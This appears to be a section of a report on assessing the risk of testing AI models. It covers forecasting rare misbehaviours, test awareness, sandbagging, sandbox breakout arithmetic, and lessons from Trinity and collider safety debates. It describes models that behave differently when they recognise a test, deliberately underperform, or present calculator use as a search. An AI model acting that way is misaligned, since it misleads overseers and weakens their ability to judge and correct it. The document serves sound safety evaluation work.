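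### Forecasting rare behaviours

Testers also need to know how often a model will do something it can do but usually doesn't. The best recent evidence on forecasting this comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and removed identifying details and the model's last reply. They had a new model write that reply and counted how often it misbehaved. After the new model's release, they measured the same behaviours in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

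For one of these models, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had made a change to the method after the model's release. Predicted and actual rates agreed fairly well across this forecast and reconstructions for two earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages would typically have a forecast of about 7 or 15. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

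The method did less well against the simpler assumption that each rate stays the same as for the previous model, which Williams and colleagues had predicted it would beat. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall. It helped mainly when something had changed, which is when a forecast matters most. The largest error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

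OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it is unsuited to forecasting rare catastrophes. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. The method also forecasts what a model usually does for ordinary users, whereas in a capability test experts push the model and may have removed its safeguards. A team could use the method for its own agents by replaying past runs with the new model. OpenAI did something similar with 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents, using another model to imitate the tools so that no commands reached live systems.

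### Why a low score does not set a ceiling

Redwood Research defines a capability test as one that produces an upper bound on what a model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only lower bounds. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Redwood's bound holds for a given setting and depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities. If someone later uses the model with better tools, the old bound no longer applies.

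The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could have done, and it can be very large. In one example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several. Testers who had relied on the first score would have underestimated the model by a factor of 14.

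In principle, a test for misuse is good enough if testers draw out more of the model's abilities than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. An agent acting on its own is harder to test, because it may use an ability that no person had thought to elicit.

The tasks can also be flawed. If a fifth of them reject correct answers, a perfect model scores 80%, and the missing fifth looks like a limit on its ability. If the tasks are too easy, every strong model scores close to 100%, and testers cannot tell a model that just passes from one that could do far more. Testers can catch some of these problems by having skilled people attempt every task and by reading the records of failed runs. They should also include tasks they expect the model to fail, because otherwise they cannot tell where its ability ends.

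### Models that recognise a test

A model may also perform differently if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company uses fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits to check whether its models behave as intended, and the limits of each method. OpenAI reports that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models detect artificial data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A new generation may detect that a test environment is artificial even if the previous one did not, and the test can then overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use.

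In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test. Depending on the model, the agents' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

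The model's belief about the test's purpose mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Infobae reports that agents that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in their material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests matched real situations only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

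*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a small experiment on an Anthropic model. In an environment that tempted it to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the purpose of the test.

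These studies concern what models choose to do. When a test measures what they can do, the danger is that a model deliberately underperforms, which is called *sandbagging*. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models already reason about how to respond strategically when they detect a test. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability if the model recognised the test. The problem seems to be growing. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

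More realistic tests can be harder for a model to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost 100% of those from traditional tests. Testers can also run the same task with different stated purposes and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the highest is the safest guide to ability, and the spread shows how much the model's beliefs about the test affect the result. A model that recognises a test may still cause harm during it, for example by mistaking a real website for part of the simulation and treating it as a permitted target.

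### How a safety judgement ages

Suppose that testers judge an environment safe because a skilled person would need about eight hours to break out of it, while the model has a horizon of two hours on similar tasks. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months and reach 5.7 hours, still below eight. If it doubled every 89 days, an estimate METR published in January 2026, it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 and reach 8.3 hours, so the testers could no longer judge the environment safe on that basis.

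In general, a margin of M lasts for D × log₂M. If the original measurement was too low by a factor of e, the margin lasts only for D × log₂(M/e). The last column below uses e = 2.3, from ErnestScribbler's analysis.

| Doubling time | Growth over six months | Fourfold margin lasts | If the first measurement was 2.3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 14 months | 5.6 months |
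| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 months | 3.2 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 178 days | 71 days |

Even these dates allow too much time, because the model would succeed half the time by the end of the margin. If the outcome could cause severe harm, the testers would want to stop relying on the judgement earlier, while success was still rare.

The harm an agent could do depends on what it can reach, which safeguards are on, and who would be affected, rather than on the length of the task. An agent can delete a company's backups in a minute, or write a harmless report that would take a person a month. The calculation is useful only when the safety judgement relies on a task being too long or difficult for the model. If the judgement relies on the agent having no internet connection, the trend is irrelevant and someone has to check the connection.

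### Setting an expiry date

Whoever signs a risk judgement should give it an expiry date, calculated from the fastest credible growth and an allowance for error in the first measurement. In the example, the judgement would expire after 71 days. The team should start retesting early enough to get the result and act on it before then. If that takes three weeks, the team has to start by day 50. Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar ideal, in which each evaluation covers a range of models that overlaps with the range covered by the next, so that no model is left out.

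Some changes should invalidate the judgement immediately, whatever the date. The most obvious is a new model. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI cautions that grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for the next. New tools, a better elicitation method, longer runs, more agents working together or the removal of a safeguard can matter just as much. The plan should name the person who watches for these changes, since AISI has admitted that in 2026 it revisited a risk judgement too late.

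Precautions should match the upper end of the forecast for the day of the test. If the test in the example is six months away, the central forecast is a horizon of 5.7 hours. If the doubling time is the faster one and the first measurement was 2.3 times too low, the forecast rises to about 19 hours. Each error is plausible, though both together are less likely than either alone. An eight-hour barrier is adequate for a 5.7-hour horizon but far too little for a 19-hour one.

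The team can prepare for the higher figure without believing it, because the consequences of error are as unequal as they were before Bravo. An overly cautious developer may isolate the test more than necessary and perhaps lose a few weeks, but too little caution may harm people outside the test. Planning for the middle of the range would leave those people exposed whenever the model did better than expected. A team that cannot take precautions for the upper end can narrow the forecast by measuring the model again shortly before the test, or it can give the agent less access.

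## Estimating the chance of catastrophe when the theory may be wrong

Once a team has forecast what a system could do, it has to put an upper limit on the harm. No practical number of test runs can establish that limit for the worst outcomes, so the team has to rely on an argument that may be wrong. Physicists faced this problem before the first nuclear explosion and before they switched on two large particle colliders. Each time, some people feared that the experiment could end life on Earth.

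### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the first of these fears to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller raised it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough to start this fusion, the energy released might heat the neighbouring air enough to continue it, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train that summer to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. They concluded that they needed more experiments.

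Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the people who fired the Trinity test in July 1945 were relying on theory. The best-known version of the argument is in a classified report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a year later.

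They compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air at a rate G. Meanwhile the electrons in the air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them, and this removes energy at a rate L. The *safety factor* is the ratio

S = L ÷ G.

If S is above 1, the air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, and the reaction dies out. When the three physicists were unsure of a figure, they chose the value that would make ignition easier. For example, they assumed that energetic nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most the likely reactions could give.

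The safety factor was above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter and reached a low of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. That seems uncomfortably close to 1, since Bravo's designers later underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5. If the fusion rate had been underestimated by as much, the true safety factor at that temperature would have been below 1.

However, no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. A nuclear explosion heats air to a few million degrees, where the safety factor is far higher. The bomb would also have to heat a large volume at once. Fusion releases fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller hot region would lose its energy to the cold air around it. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, heating enough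 air would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. That estimate did not depend on the unmeasured fusion rate, so an error in the rate would not by itself have made the test dangerous.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that Konopinski and his colleagues also allowed in their report for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they thought further work highly desirable.

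Some of that work was done in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, without telling the experimenters what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that igniting the oceans would require both a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has.

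The argument was therefore correct, with a much larger margin than 1.6 suggests, but the measurement that confirmed it came years after Trinity. The physicists had only partly met the standard of checking a critical assumption before the test, although their wartime laboratory had no accelerator built for the purpose and they had at least two separate reasons to expect safety.

Bethe (2020), a 1946 essay republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives another argument, comparing the air around a bomb with the centre of an ordinary star, which is at about 20 million degrees. The air is much cooler, so its nuclei should react less often. This argument depends on a good estimate of the air's temperature, whereas the energy balance depends on a good estimate of the fusion rate, so a mistake in one argument would not necessarily affect the other.

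### The three-in-a-million figure

Many accounts of Trinity give a probability that the atmosphere would ignite, usually three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Inside Science, she wrote that he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, and the article gives no exact figure for the calculated risk.

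Kent doubts that anyone calculated such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had written in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected her, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives.

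The three-in-a-million figure is poor evidence about the danger but some evidence about what risk a senior scientist considered acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, though Compton may never have calculated this.

Bethe had much better grounds for his answer than Compton had for the figure. But "impossible" holds only if the physics is right and the physicists applied it correctly. A decision-maker also has to consider the chance that the physics or its application is wrong, which neither man quantified.

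### Three fears about colliders

A particle collider accelerates two beams almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, started up in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that people feared the two colliders might cause.

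One fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could start a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another was that a collision might produce a *strangelet*, a small lump of matter containing strange quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. The wrong kind of strangelet would absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet. People also feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth.

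The theoretical case against a strangelet disaster is that several unlikely conditions would all have to hold. In Kent's version, strange matter must be stable, some of it must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make it. The strangelet must then survive long enough to come almost to rest in ordinary matter, and then consume nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing. But Kent thinks the last two would be plausible if the first three held, so listing five conditions makes the disaster look less likely than it is. If each condition had an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. If the last two were nearly certain once the others held, it would be close to one in 1,000.

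#### The argument from cosmic rays

Physicists did not want to rely on theory alone when the Earth was at stake, so they looked for evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 about the decay of empty space, and it works for other disasters too. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how strangelets behave, provided that the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones.

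When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, however, the debris keeps moving fast and may pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to stay and grow. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and a colleague, who assessed the risk for CERN, tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers see few such explosions, which limits how often collisions can make dangerous strangelets. The group used this limit to derive an upper bound of two in a billion on the chance of catastrophe for each year that RHIC ran.

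The argument has many more steps than the simple one about the Moon. Ord and his co-authors count about 30. They calculate that if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the argument was supposed to establish.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified an overlooked flaw in the argument that particle collisions are safe because the Earth has survived them. Observers can only be alive on planets that have survived, so they will find their own planet intact however often collisions destroy others. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year. The result was reassuring, but RHIC had by then been running for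 five years on the uncorrected argument.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) used a sequence of arguments to assess the danger from black holes at the LHC. As Ord and colleagues summarise them, several physical theories predict that any black hole made there would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, black holes made by a collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, and it seems that black holes that did so would also evaporate. If both arguments were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense and would capture them easily. Astronomers can see that these stars have survived much longer than that would allow.

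### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent objected that the physicists who gave upper bounds on the risk from RHIC had called those bounds reassuring without working out how much harm they allowed. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and the true risk may be lower than the bounds, or even zero. But he argued that if a bound is the only evidence of safety, the decision-maker should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound.

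One way to answer is to multiply the bound by the number of people who would die, about six billion at the time. The table shows the results for the strangelet bounds over RHIC's planned ten years. The Brookhaven figures come from the laboratory's own review committee, which considered three cases with different assumptions about how collisions produce strangelets.

| Bound | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
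|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious case | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| CERN group, if the Earth's destruction were very slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, middle case | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious case | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The committee originally said that bounds ten times weaker than its last two left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that its main bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that bound was two in a billion a year, which adds up to 100% over 500 million years, so it is consistent with RHIC destroying the Earth within that time.

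Kent argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. People usually consider a small chance of a very large loss at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size, which is why they buy insurance. A risk at the CERN group's bound, with the same expected death toll, should therefore have been unacceptable too. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but rejecting that calculation requires another way to compare a small risk to everyone with a larger risk to a few. Kent found none in the published discussions.

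For a stricter standard, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below one in a million. He took five deaths as typical of the accidents they covered. The same expected number of deaths, spread over a disaster that kills six billion, gives

(0.000001 × 5) ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year,

or one in a million billion. If future generations count as much as living people, he estimates that the limit should be some ten million times lower still.

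The stricter figures are less convincing than the comparison with 120 deaths. Rules for nuclear waste are among the most cautious that governments make, and Kent concedes that his calculation leaves out the benefits of the research, which might include a small chance of saving many lives. He also deliberately ignores the theoretical arguments, although the Brookhaven committee considered them sufficient without the bounds. But ignoring them is fair when judging a bound that was presented as adequate on its own, as both groups at first presented theirs.

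The Moon argument also has a statistical weakness. Suppose that, at a given level of risk at RHIC, cosmic rays should have created N dangerous strangelets on the Moon during its lifetime. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e⁻ᴺ. Kent notes that the committee's published bounds correspond to N = 1, or a 37% chance of survival, so the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk at that level. To be 95% confident, the committee would have needed N = 3, which would have made every bound three times higher. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent's record of clean runs.

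After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven committee removed the reassuring comments and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new government approval based on the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the original version. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it, rather than calculate a bound first and then look for a standard that it meets. Some of those involved at CERN and Brookhaven had suggested comparing the bounds with the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, which Kent puts at about one in a billion a year. He objects that the existence of an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

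### Allowing for a flawed argument

Everything in the table assumes that the physicists reasoned correctly. Ord and his co-authors provide a way to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report normally gives only P(X|A). The decision-maker needs P(X), and the second half of the formula can be much larger than the first.

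Suppose that a report calculates a catastrophe risk of one in a billion. The argument seems very solid, so the decision-maker gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, and the decision-maker gives that a one-in-a-thousand chance as well. The two parts are then

0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. If the catastrophe did occur, the cause would almost certainly be a flaw in the argument rather than the one-in-a-billion accident that the report described.

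If the team refined its calculation and lowered the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total risk would still be one in a million. The team would do better to look for mistakes in the argument, or to change the experiment so that less can go wrong if the argument fails.

In general, a flaw in the theory could just as easily make the risk estimate too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. For an ordinary risk of 10%, correcting for possible flaws would hardly matter.

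#### How often arguments fail

The formula is useful even with a rough estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors divide arguments into three parts that can each fail. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as Bravo's designers left out the lithium-7 reaction. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

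An argument is sound only if all three parts are. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.988,

which leaves a failure chance of about 1.2%, mostly from the model.

Evidence on real error rates is indirect. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical analysis suggests they would retract one in 1,000 to one in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

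None of these figures is a failure rate for safety reports. Many errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, and more people check a report on whether a machine will destroy the Earth than a typical medical paper. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. One in 1,000 is a reasonable failure rate for a careful argument in well-tested physics, though it is optimistic for one that also depends on a new technology and an organisation's routine procedures.

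The space shuttle is an example of the second kind. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls that NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were about right and the managers were wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

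The other unknown, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and his co-authors tried working backwards from the number of expected deaths society might accept. Suppose that number is at most 1,000, and that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument were flawed would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for such confidence, and concluded in 2008 that the safety report should not be treated as conclusive.

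The LHC has since run for years without incident, but this does little to settle the disagreement, because a risk of one in a million would probably have left the same record. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which they admit nobody knows. If someone thinks that chance is one in a million, perhaps because most flaws would be harmless slips, the LHC easily passes. The formula cannot show which estimate is right, but it does show that the two sides need to argue about this number.

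### What a second argument adds

Since any argument may be flawed, it might seem that no amount of analysis could make a risk acceptable. But a second argument can help a great deal if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. In the example, suppose that a second team reaches the same figure of one in a billion by a different route, again with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is

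0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Multiplying the one-in-a-million chance that both arguments fail by the one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if they do gives one in a billion. Adding the one-in-a-billion risk that remains when the reasoning is sound brings the total to about two in a billion. The second argument reduces the risk by a factor of about 500, even though it is no better than the first.

The gain shrinks quickly if part of each argument's one-in-1,000 chance of failure comes from a shared assumption, because both arguments fail if that assumption is false.

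| Share of each argument's failure risk that is common to both | Chance that both fail | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 12 in a billion |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 102 in a billion |
| 50% | 500 in a million | 501 in a billion |
| All | 1,000 in a million | 1,001 in a billion |

If only a tenth of the failure risk is shared by both arguments, the second argument reduces the total risk about tenfold instead of 500-fold. If all of it is shared, the second argument does not reduce the risk at all, even if it looks different from the first.

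In the collider debate, some people suggested informally that the theoretical arguments and the cosmic-ray bounds might be convincing together even if neither was enough alone. Kent warns that the two are not independent. Deriving a bound from the Moon requires assumptions about how collisions produce strangelets and how fast those strangelets move. If current theory is wrong about strange matter, those assumptions may be wrong too. The arguments about black holes are better in this respect because each one assumes that the previous one has failed.

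Two calculations by colleagues who want the same answer may also share a mistake that favors it. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* discusses a complaint of this kind by Richard Posner, an American judge.

That 2008 paper recounts Posner's charge that the four physicists on Brookhaven's committee had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. It replies that two of the four were experimentalists who, to its author's knowledge, had never worked on the same experiment. The two were therefore less likely to share habits of calculation, but both could still have wanted the collider to run. Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid such projects, and lawyers have since asked whether courts could judge them. Ord and his co-authors suggest appointing one team to assess the risk objectively and another to try to show that the danger is real, and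 having the teams criticise each other's work over several rounds.

### Would this forbid everything?

If a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw can count against an experiment, it may seem that no activity is safe, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of paying. Someone who always multiplies probability by harm would have to pay anyone who threatened a large enough harm.

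Ord and his co-authors reply that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists could describe how it might cause a disaster, and leaving it switched off would prevent that disaster. This reply works for the pencil but less well when inaction has dangers of its own. A cancelled experiment might have led to a discovery that saved many lives, and people can describe a mechanism for that too, although usually a vaguer one.

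Price defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection, but replies briefly that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that the objection has little force for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

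This reply shows why decision-makers should take the debate about AI seriously, but it is less useful for deciding whether to run a single test. The estimates Price has in mind are about the long-term development of AI, and someone who gives a 5% chance of eventual disaster may still think that a particular test contributes only a tiny part of that risk. Price also acknowledges that leading AI researchers disagree, so a decision-maker who is told to trust the experts must still choose which ones. And he doesn't say what to do when a risk really is tiny, which is the case the objection is about.

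He suggests commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The same probability of a disaster that would kill eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. That is more than six times the figure Kent considered plainly unacceptable for RHIC, so people who agree that a big enough danger deserves attention can still disagree widely about how low the risk must be.

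A test team can avoid much of this dispute by letting a remote possibility affect the decision only if two conditions are met. Someone can describe how the test would cause the harm in enough detail for another person to look for a flaw, and the team has some way to reduce the risk, such as a further measurement or a smaller first run. Kent makes a similar point in reply to the complaint that his standards would halt science. He thinks more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have lowered the RHIC bounds substantially.

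### What carries over to AI tests

The figures for an AI test are usually much larger than one in a billion, but the formula works in the same way. Suppose that a team puts the chance that its agent will affect an outside system at one in 10,000, because the sandbox has no internet connection. Experience suggests a one-in-50 chance that someone has configured the sandbox wrongly and left a connection open. If so, the team thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the agent will find the connection and use it on a real target. The total is

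0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0051,

or about one in 200, roughly 50 times the team's original figure.

A stronger sandbox that reduced the first risk tenfold would leave the total at about one in 200. But if someone tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test, and this caught nine out of ten such mistakes, the total would fall to about one in 1,700. These numbers are invented, but a misconfiguration did leave a connection open in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models.

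Safety arguments about AI models often share assumptions as well. A team may argue that its model cannot break out, because it scored poorly on hacking tasks, and would not try, because it behaved well in earlier tests. Both arguments assume that the model showed its real abilities and tendencies in those tests, so they are not independent, even if each seems to reduce the chance of a breakout by a factor of 100. If the model recognised that it was being tested and adjusted its behaviour, both could fail together.

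An agent would have to do many things to cause serious harm, such as finding a way out, breaking into another system and avoiding detection. If the model is more capable than the team believes, all of these become easier together. Multiplying their separate chances would therefore make the risk look far too small, as it would with the conditions for a dangerous strangelet.

The most important difference from the colliders is that AI testers have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument when a model is more capable than any before it. Nature had already produced huge numbers of collisions more energetic than those at RHIC or the LHC, so physicists could treat the new experiments as weaker versions of something that had happened many times. If a developer's previous model has done millions of tasks with the same tools and access without causing serious harm, that is evidence about similar models,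 but a more capable model may be able to cause harm in ways the earlier one could not.

The argument from experience does work when it runs from stronger models to weaker ones. Suppose a team wants to repeat a test on an older model, and stronger models have been in wide use for a year with the same access and as few safeguards as the test would involve. Their record is then reasonably good evidence about the older model, as long as nobody has given it better tools or trained it further in a harmful skill. Experience offers the least protection when the test is of the newest and most capable model with its safeguards off.

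For those tests, the team has more reason to limit P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument about the model is wrong. It can do this without predicting the model's abilities, for example by running the test on a copied network with no physical connection to any other.

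## Weighing what the test would teach against what it might do

Some risk remains however well a team isolates a test, so the test is worth running only if at least one possible result would change someone's decision. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a later decision from knowing the result. If a developer would add the same safeguards whatever the score, the test has no value for that decision.

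### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a dangerous capability with probability 0.2. If it does, releasing it without added safeguards will cause a loss of 100, in whatever units the developer uses for harm. Safeguards would prevent that loss but impose a loss of 10. Without a test, an unprotected release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the developer does better to add the safeguards and accept the loss of 10.

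Now suppose that a test is available. It has a *sensitivity* of 0.8, which means that it flags 80% of the models that have the capability, and a *specificity* of 0.95, which means that it clears 95% of those that lack it. The possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Model lacks the capability | 0.04 | 0.76 |

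A flagged model has the capability with probability 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 80%, so the developer adds safeguards. A cleared model still has it with probability 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%. Releasing that model unprotected has an expected cost of 5, which is less than the safeguards would cost. The expected cost with the test is therefore

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6,

compared with 10 without it, so the test is worth 4.

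If the harm from an accident during the test would be 1,000, the test is worth running only if the probability of an accident is below 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4%. That probability has to include the chance that the team's safety argument is wrong. The sandbox in the earlier example would fail this standard because an agent had a one-in-200 chance of affecting an outside system. It would pass after someone checked it for an open connection, which cut the chance to about one in 1,700.

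The estimated damage from an accident also has to include harm to outsiders. A developer that counted only its own losses, and put them at 100 instead of 1,000, would accept an accident probability of up to 4%.

The value of the test falls quickly as it becomes less sensitive:

| Sensitivity | Value of the test | Highest acceptable accident probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 0.76% |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 0.58% |
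| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.40% |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.22% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

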